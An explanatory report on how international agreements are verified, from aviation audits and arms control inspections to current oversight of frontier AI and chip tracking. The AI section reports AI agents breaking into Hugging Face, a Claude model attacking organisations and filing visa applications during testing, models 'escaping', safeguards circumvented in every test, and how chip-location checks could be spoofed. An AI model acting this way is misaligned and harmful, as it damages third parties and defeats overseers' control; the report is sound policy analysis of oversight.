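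Results also go out of date. ICAO carried out 36 full safety audits from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, it would need about 16 years to audit every member once, although it also makes shorter checks and prioritizes higher-risk countries. Six members had never had an audit by the end of 2024: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

A country's score can change a great deal between audits. In repeat audits from 2014 to 2024, 50 scores rose, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of about 15. From 2022 to 2024, 25 rose by an average of 11.2 points and 17 fell by an average of 17.0, so the average change was slightly negative. Some of these changes may reflect revised questions or different auditors, but an old score is a poor guide to a country's present oversight.

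ICAO can't simply send more teams. It had 114 qualified auditors and experts on its list, many on loan from the governments it audits. States also ask to postpone visits, often so late that ICAO can't arrange another audit in time. In ICAO's separate aviation security programme, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of audits. A country that repeatedly puts off a safety audit can now face a formal demand for information and eventually a published safety concern.

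Audits are also only as good as the standards they check against, and the regulated industries help write those standards. Regulators need engineers who know how ships and aircraft work, and most of these engineers work for the companies. The standards may therefore require only what companies already do. At the IMO, there can be very little separation between regulator and industry. A private company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, and its staff have represented the country in negotiations.

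Companies sometimes do part of the checking themselves. The United States has long scored well in ICAO's audits, but its regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the American certificate. A flawed control system repeatedly pushed down the noses of two of the aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed before the United States grounded it two days after China.

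## What explains the differences between regimes

The regimes described so far range from in-person inspections of missiles to reports that nobody outside the government checks. In the table, "what is protected" covers whatever the rules hide from the people checking compliance or leave to the state.

| Regime | Members | Who checks | Access | Trigger | What is protected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
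| IAEA safeguards | 190 states in 2025 | Agency inspectors | Declared sites, and more under an additional protocol | Routine schedule or agency request | Commercial secrets; military plants of the five nuclear-weapon states | Board finding, referral to the Security Council |
| New START (2011–2026) | 2 | Each other's inspectors | Declared bases and depots | Choice of the inspecting side, 18 visits a year | Warhead design | Dispute between the two, suspension |
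| Chemical weapons | 193 | OPCW inspectors | Declared plants, any site on challenge | Routine selection or a member's demand | Trade and military secrets | Public finding, loss of voting rights |
| Biological weapons | Nearly 190 | Nobody | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Biodefence work and company secrets | Inquiry, if no permanent member vetoes it |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | 179 ratifications | Shared sensors; each state judges | Remote; visits only once in force | Sensor signal; 30 votes for a visit | Military sites | Left to governments |
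| Paris Agreement | 194 | Experts from other states | Reports; visits by consent | Report every two years | Choice of target and policy | Published advice |
| Montreal Protocol | 198 | Secretariat and a committee of parties | Reports | Yearly report or referral | Factories, since nobody inspects them | Aid, caution, loss of trading rights |
| Health regulations | 196 | WHO staff | Visits by permission | Outbreak | Control of the outbreak site | International alert, no penalty |
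| Aviation safety | 193 | ICAO auditors | National regulator | Schedule based on risk | Right to depart from a standard | Other states refuse airlines |
| Shipping | Flag and port states | IMO auditors, port inspectors | Government offices, ships in port | Audit cycle or a ship's arrival | Little once a ship is in port | Detention of the ship |
| Money laundering (FATF) | About 40, with over 200 places committed | Experts from other governments | Laws, officials and banks | Evaluation round | Little | Public listing, reaction by banks |

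Most of these regimes include nearly every state, so membership does little to explain why their checks range from challenge inspections to none at all. Political scientists have looked for explanations in what a check reveals, who suffers from a violation and who can see the violation.

### When inspectors see too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often save money by agreeing on limits, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, a fear that a state could remove by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse this access because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as weak points in a base's defences. A deal therefore needs monitoring that makes detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the monitoring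 state would gain more by attacking or starting an arms race than by keeping the deal.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. State B has promised not to build a certain weapon, and state A monitors B. A secret attempt would cost B 4 units and have a 20 per cent chance of success within a year. Success would leave B 80 units better off than if the deal collapsed, so the attempt is worth 0.2 × 80 − 4 = 12 units. But B would lose the benefits of the deal, worth 20 units, if it succeeded (because A would then notice the weapon) or if it failed and A detected the attempt. If *p* is A's chance of detecting a failed attempt, cheating doesn't pay when

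20 × (0.2 + 0.8 × *p*) ≥ 12

so *p* must be at least 0.5.

A may also be tempted to break the deal, by attacking B. Keeping the deal is worth 30 units to A, and an attack would be worth 10 units if there were no inspectors. Without inspectors, A has a 20 per cent chance of detecting an attempt by B to break the deal. Each further 10 percentage points of detection requires more access, which adds 4 units to the value of an attack if B's weapons factories are separate from its other secrets, and 8 units if they are inside military bases.

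| A's chance of detecting an attempt | Enough to deter B? | Value of attack, separate factories | Value of attack, factories inside bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | No | 18 | 26 |
| 50% | Yes | 22 | 34 |
| 60% | Yes | 26 | 42 |
| 80% | Yes | 34 | 58 |

With separate factories, a detection rate of 50 or 60 per cent deters B and still leaves A better off keeping the deal. If the factories are inside bases, A would rather attack once the detection rate passes 45 per cent, and a rate of 45 per cent is too low to deter B. No level of openness can then both deter B and keep A from attacking, even though both states would gain from a deal.

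Better satellites could make the deal possible by letting A reach 50 per cent without entering B's territory. Coe and Vaynman think this is why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 and the similar SALT I talks later succeeded. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. With enough access, A would learn of any attempt to cheat at once, so the deal would leave A no more exposed than before.

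### Palaces, battleships and one missile factory

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was in charge of both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspections that could clear Iraq would also have shown the United States how to reach him. He had reason to fear this. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

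Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one without inspections. Aircraft were harder to control because a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection.

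In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting missile sites at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to sensitive American factories. In the second round, negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

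The INF case supports the theory but also shows how hard it is to test. The missiles were the same in both rounds, but the inspection procedure and the Soviet leadership's view of the risk changed. A researcher who already knows that the talks succeeded may too easily conclude that the risk was mild. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by using records of what officials thought at the time. They also point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the races were important but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

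Domestic politics may matter more than it does in their model. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power between the two INF rounds fits this explanation and the earlier one equally well.

### Telling a weapon from its civil relatives

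Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why inspection exposes more secrets for some weapons than for others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civil ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies on both properties, and War on the Rocks applies their work to AI.

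| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no deals |

An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. The country can tolerate the visit because inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. Satellites are harder to monitor because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and because armed forces and companies depend on satellites for many other purposes. During talks in the late 1970s on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but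 it could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Those talks failed, as did two further attempts in the 1980s.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently, arguing that Soviet missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, both used the same boosters and launch sites. By about 1970, the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets did not. Satellite cameras improved over the same years, so it is difficult to say how much each change contributed.

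Chemical weapons fit the scheme less neatly because they are subject to inspections even though the chemical industry supplies much of the economy and a pesticide plant can resemble a nerve-agent plant. Vaynman and Volpe group them with nuclear technology because armies used them for only a few purposes. They place modern biotechnology among the hopeless cases and cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification, as support. Both classifications are defensible, but Vaynman and Volpe made them knowing how the treaties had turned out. They expect military AI to be a hopeless case too, whereas a War on the Rocks article places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology.

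### Victims who notice for themselves

*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) argues that whether states need inspectors depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily detect it and whether their governments want to protect them.

In trade, an exporter whose goods face an illegal tariff usually knows what happened and who did it, and its government usually has reason to take up the complaint. The World Trade Organization therefore relies heavily on disputes that its members bring, although it also reviews their policies itself. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a strong central monitoring system because the victims of violations are governments that lend money, and they can't easily see what a borrower is doing. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) compares the two approaches to fire alarms, which victims set off, and police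 patrols, which search whether or not anyone has complained.

Monitoring tends to be weak when governments don't share the victims' interests, as with human rights treaties. A prisoner knows that guards have beaten him, but the government that would have to act on his complaint may employ those guards. Most human rights bodies do little more than collect governments' own reports, though some treaties let individuals complain directly.

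Dai's theory also fits shipping, because a port would suffer if an unsafe ship sank or leaked oil there, and its inspectors can board the ship to check. People living near a secret plutonium store would not notice it, so nuclear safeguards need routine inspections. Biological weapons fit the theory less well. Potential victims cannot detect a secret laboratory and their governments want to protect them, which should favour a central inspectorate, yet none exists. Explaining its absence requires considering what inspectors would reveal. Coe and Vaynman's theory also has limits, since it explains little about the monitoring of tariffs or the treatment of prisoners.

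Dai warns against copying nuclear or chemical inspections into environmental agreements without checking that states have similar incentives. In a later book, *International Institutions and National Policies*, Dai argues that even weak institutions can change what governments do by helping campaigners and other domestic groups. The campaigners who got Chinese foam makers to admit using CFC-11 had no treaty powers.

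### Scores and counts from 2026

In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament analysing a treaty database. Three of the resulting papers try to measure patterns that other researchers had described in case studies.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The score combines the number of checks, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, how automatically inspections start, provisions on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons.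 That gap is modest compared with the difference of about 45 points between START I and the Seabed Treaty. The paper concludes that a weapon's danger affects how intensively it is verified, but that the politics of the negotiations better explains the exceptions.

The scores depend on weights chosen by Wan and colleagues, who gave the number of checks and the depth of access a weight of 2 each, and the independence of inspectors less. Suppose one treaty scores 90 for its number of checks and 20 for independence, while another scores 50 and 80. The first treaty scores higher overall, 67 to 60, if the number of checks counts double, but lower, 55 to 65, if the weights are equal. The ranking is therefore partly a matter of opinion. Wan and colleagues are open about this and let readers change the weights in an online tool. The Antarctic Treaty's score of 17.35 is especially odd, since that treaty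 opens every station in Antarctica to its main parties' observers at all times.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, 95 per cent of mechanisms had the parties inspect each other. In multilateral treaties, 47.4 per cent used inspectors from an institution, compared with 4.9 per cent in bilateral ones. This difference is large enough that it would remain even if some mechanisms were misclassified. But because the study counts mechanisms rather than treaties, a detailed treaty counts many times, and a few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia may supply much of the bilateral figure. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means were in bilateral treaties, so any score that rewards those clauses favours bilateral treaties.

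The widest survey, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation or none. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. This is a share of agreements, in which a minor one counts the same as the NPT, although a heading in the paper gives it as a share of all regulated weapons. The paper also lists SALT, the INF Treaty and START as examples of independent inspection, but SALT had no inspectors, and those under the other two worked for the rival governments.

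The same paper counts 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and concludes that verification needs a rare period of trust between vulnerable rivals. The count shows a real decline in new treaties but omits growth within old ones, such as the spread of the IAEA's additional protocol. Another article in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are better.

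All three papers come from a two-day workshop, and dozens of treaties are few for separating causes that tend to occur together. More fundamentally, the database contains only agreements that states concluded. If fear of exposure is strong enough to stop negotiations, the clearest cases, such as the proposed missile freeze of 1964 and the proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons, are missing, and the database will understate how much this fear matters. Koremenos and Raustiala avoid one kind of bias by drawing nearly 200 agreements on many subjects at random from the UN's treaty collection, but their sample also excludes treaties that were never concluded.

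### Testing the four conditions

The number of members in a treaty is a good predictor of who does the checking. New START's two members sent their own inspectors, whereas the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate. Inspecting one another would have required arrangements between 18,528 pairs of states. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an agreement is easier to reach when fewer countries are needed to make it work. But the number of members doesn't determine how thorough the checks are, as the contrast between the chemical and biological weapons treaties shows.

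The best comparison in support of sovereignty as an explanation is between the IAEA's compulsory safeguards inspections and its voluntary safety reviews, which often take place at the same plants. The INF Treaty is harder to explain this way, because the Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades and then let them live beside a missile factory. It was as sovereign in 1987 as in 1980, but its leaders had changed their minds about how much they would lose by admitting inspectors. Sovereignty therefore explains why inspections need a state's consent much better than it explains when states will consent.

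Interwar arms negotiations are a clean test of whether technical verifiability matters, because the same governments negotiated over warships and aircraft in the same period. They limited warships, which they could observe from outside, but failed to limit aircraft, which they couldn't. Coal-fired power stations don't fit this pattern, because they would be easy to inspect but the Paris Agreement doesn't require inspections.

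Iran's 2015 nuclear deal supports domain sensitivity as an explanation. It required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman argue that regular access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future war. New START fits the explanation less well, since it allowed inspectors within metres of nuclear missiles. But they could count the warheads without learning their design, which suggests that the secrecy of a place matters less than what inspectors have to learn there.

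Verifiability and sensitivity explain more together than separately, and together they help to explain why states accept inspectors at civil nuclear plants but not in biological laboratories. Neither explains why states don't accept inspectors at the power stations, which also hold few secrets. Other governments haven't wanted inspections there enough to overcome the objections.

None of the four conditions covers how much information other states want. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the need for monitoring grows with the advantage a state would gain by cheating, so a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer checks than a limit of a hundred weapons. But Lamberth and Scharre argue that states are more willing to give up weapons of little military value, which is one reason they have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. The weapons that most need checking are therefore often the ones states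 least want to limit. The biological weapons ban fits this pattern, since many Western governments doubted the weapons' military value and were content to give them up without inspections.

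## How AI commitments are checked today

AI has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA or the OPCW. As of December 2026, the European Union is the only international body with legal powers to examine frontier models. The other arrangements are voluntary tests, self-reporting, private audits and talks between governments.

| Arrangement | Who has to comply | What they report or open | Who may look | After a breach |
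|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Companies that offer these models in the EU | Documents, incidents and, on demand, the model | AI Office and experts it appoints | Fines, restriction or recall |
| UK and US testing institutes | Nobody | Whatever a developer agrees to share | Institute staff | Nothing |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, by promise only | Internal controls | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
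| OECD reporting | Nobody | Answers to a questionnaire | Anyone can read the answers | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC certification | Companies that want a certificate | Management records | Private auditors | Loss of the certificate |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Periodic reports | Other parties | Discussion |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing compulsory | Nobody has special access | Nothing |
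| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Serious incidents, not yet defined | Nobody | Nothing announced |

### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

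Every provider must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models have further duties to reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

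The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. As with the thresholds for declaring chemical plants, the harder problem is making sure that everything above the threshold is declared. The Commission can classify a model itself if the provider doesn't notify it, but it first has to find out that the model exists and roughly how much compute went into it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three campaign and research groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results independently.

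The AI Office usually starts by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model. A panel of 60 independent scientists can trigger an investigation with an alert. The Office also takes complaints from whistleblowers and from companies that build on other companies' models. The law sets no schedule of routine inspections, so the system relies on warnings like these.

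When the European Commission evaluates an AI model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Evaluators can ask for as much access as the company's employees have. They can also require the company to switch off logging of their activity, which helps prevent the company from learning the test questions.

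New START inspectors never saw an uncovered warhead, but the EU can demand a model's weights, which are also highly sensitive because a thief who copied them could run the model. The EU has this power because it sets the conditions for selling in its own market, whereas the United States and Russia each needed the other's consent. The EU protects secrets mainly by controlling what evaluators do with them. Outside experts must keep information confidential and maintain adequate security, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. Checking past contracts is sensible, but it may shrink the pool of candidates, since people who know how to test frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them.

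Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce the risk from a model if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the company had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, that fine would deter only violations worth less than €300 million to it. Releasing a frontier model a few months early could be worth more. The threat of losing the European market is probably the stronger deterrent, as it is for airlines.

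### The first requests

The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. A missing summary is the easiest violation to find, because anyone can see that a company has not published one.

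The harder cases concern the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October and sent more questions in November. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

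Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Both companies may argue that the AI Act does not cover what happened. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, not those in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading makes practical sense, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it would give the Commission authority only after the escape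 it wants to prevent, and a court may still reject it.

The Commission learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is now building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements. It has not announced any evaluation in which it used its right to see a model's weights.

### Testing by invitation

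Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. The institute measures what models can do but has no rule to judge them against, so it monitors rather than verifies.

In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of tests. The institute's staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. These results could support a company's claim of progress or a critic's claim that safeguards still fail, but they don't oblige anyone to delay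 a release.

The United States has a similar body in its Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements, also voluntary, to let its predecessor test their models before and after release.

In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving the British institute their models before release. It argued that the developers were American and that the United States should check their models first, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1.

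The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the decision, and the United States had reversed it by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

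This is unusually clear evidence that sovereignty can limit checks on AI. Access changed when the American government changed its position, while the companies, the institute and the kind of testing stayed the same. The companies' desire to protect their secrets cannot easily explain the interruption, since they had willingly shared earlier models. The White House may also have worried about leaks, but it gave a different reason.

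A request was enough because the companies had no legal duty to Britain. Some proposals for stricter regulation might make testing a condition of sale in Britain. A company that obeyed the White House would then risk losing British customers. The EU is in a stronger position, but no one yet knows what a company would do if Washington told it to refuse a European evaluation. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

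### Promises to the White House

On 29 September, days after the request to stop sharing models with Britain, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

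An outside auditor could tell a company's board things that staff would rather leave out. But an auditor can find a breach only if the company's promises are precise, and no authority can fine the company for breaking them.

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Within a week the Force said that companies had a national security duty to report security incidents and fix the problems. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement, as reported, did not explain how the government would monitor compliance or punish companies that failed to report. On 17 October Clayton said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting.

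Such reporting would cover incidents like one in 2026, when a test model from Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic informed the department, which had not processed any of them. An official might have noticed the strange pattern anyway, but could not have known from the forms alone which company's model had sent them.

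The United States can legally regulate companies on its own territory, so foreign interference doesn't explain why the accord is voluntary. The government has chosen to keep its control over developers informal while resisting outside control over them. Sovereignty in this case protects the government's freedom to decide who checks American models and how strictly.

### Company reports and technical standards

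The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs a reporting scheme for a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models, govern themselves and label AI-generated content. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

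The OECD publishes companies' answers but does not audit them. The questions are open-ended, so one company may describe a test in detail while another says only that it carries out tests. Customers and researchers can compare a company's answers with its other statements, and next year's answers with this year's. The scheme has no expert review like the one for climate reports under the Paris Agreement. A company can also avoid awkward questions by not filing.

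Technical standards go further because an outside auditor can check whether a company meets them. The best-known is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It requires companies to manage AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records, and correcting problems. A private certification body examines the evidence and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly follow-up visits.

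Auditors check whether the company follows a sound process, much as ICAO's auditors examine a national regulator rather than every aircraft. A certified company could still release a dangerous model if its managers recorded the risk and accepted it. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors but doesn't remove this conflict of interest.

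The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Companies will assess many of these systems themselves, but some, especially those in products such as medical devices, need an outside assessor.

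The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, national authorities will have little to enforce in this area. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign it or show another way that it meets the law.

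### Reports and discussions among governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty, which takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council members.

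The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each party decides whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or to address the risks they pose in another way. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and help settle disputes, but it cannot send inspectors or impose penalties. A person harmed by a government's AI system would mainly depend on that government's own courts and oversight bodies, which is the usual weakness of human rights monitoring.

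The United Nations created two bodies in August 2025 that do even less checking. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses published research on AI's risks and benefits once a year. Governments, companies and others can discuss the findings in the other body, the Global Dialogue, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel cannot demand data from a developer, and the Dialogue does not judge whether anyone has kept a promise. The panel's assessments could still help governments agree on a rule later if they accept the evidence.

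The EU is pursuing a stronger agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Trump opposes the idea. On 19 November, he promised Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would resist "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

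Trump has been more willing to talk to China directly. After he met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

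Countries report outbreaks to the WHO under written criteria. Without similar criteria for AI, an official in Beijing or Washington could decide that an escaped model was a domestic matter, and the other government could not show that this broke the agreement.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common methods would help with any later agreement, because two governments that test for the same ability in different ways can reach different conclusions about the same model. But sharing methods does not give either country access to the other's models.

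When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

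None of the terms the two governments have announced provides for verification. Each would learn of an incident in the other country only if the other reported it, a company or victim made it public, or its own intelligence services discovered it.

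## What outsiders could observe about AI development

Developers use tens of thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of staff to train frontier models, and outsiders might notice all of these. The finished model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. How well outsiders can check a rule therefore depends on whether it covers the resources used in training or the finished model.

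Baker and colleagues would have inspectors test whether a developer's declaration is correct by checking that the developer did the work it declared and that this work complied with the rule. Inspectors also have to test whether the declaration is complete, which means finding out whether the declared chips did anything else and whether anyone has undeclared chips.

### Chips and their supply chain

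Chips are easier to track than most other parts of AI development because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, much as the IAEA follows nuclear material.

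A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the list and install cameras to detect removals. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. But border guards can't detect smuggled chips with the instruments they use for plutonium, because chips are not radioactive.

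Software could also check roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

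A registry of new chips would leave out chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific facilities. Inspectors with legal powers could locate more, since Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities.

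### Data centres

Large data centres have conspicuous cooling equipment and power lines, and they give off a lot of heat. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a site with hundreds of thousands of such chips uses about as much power as a small city.

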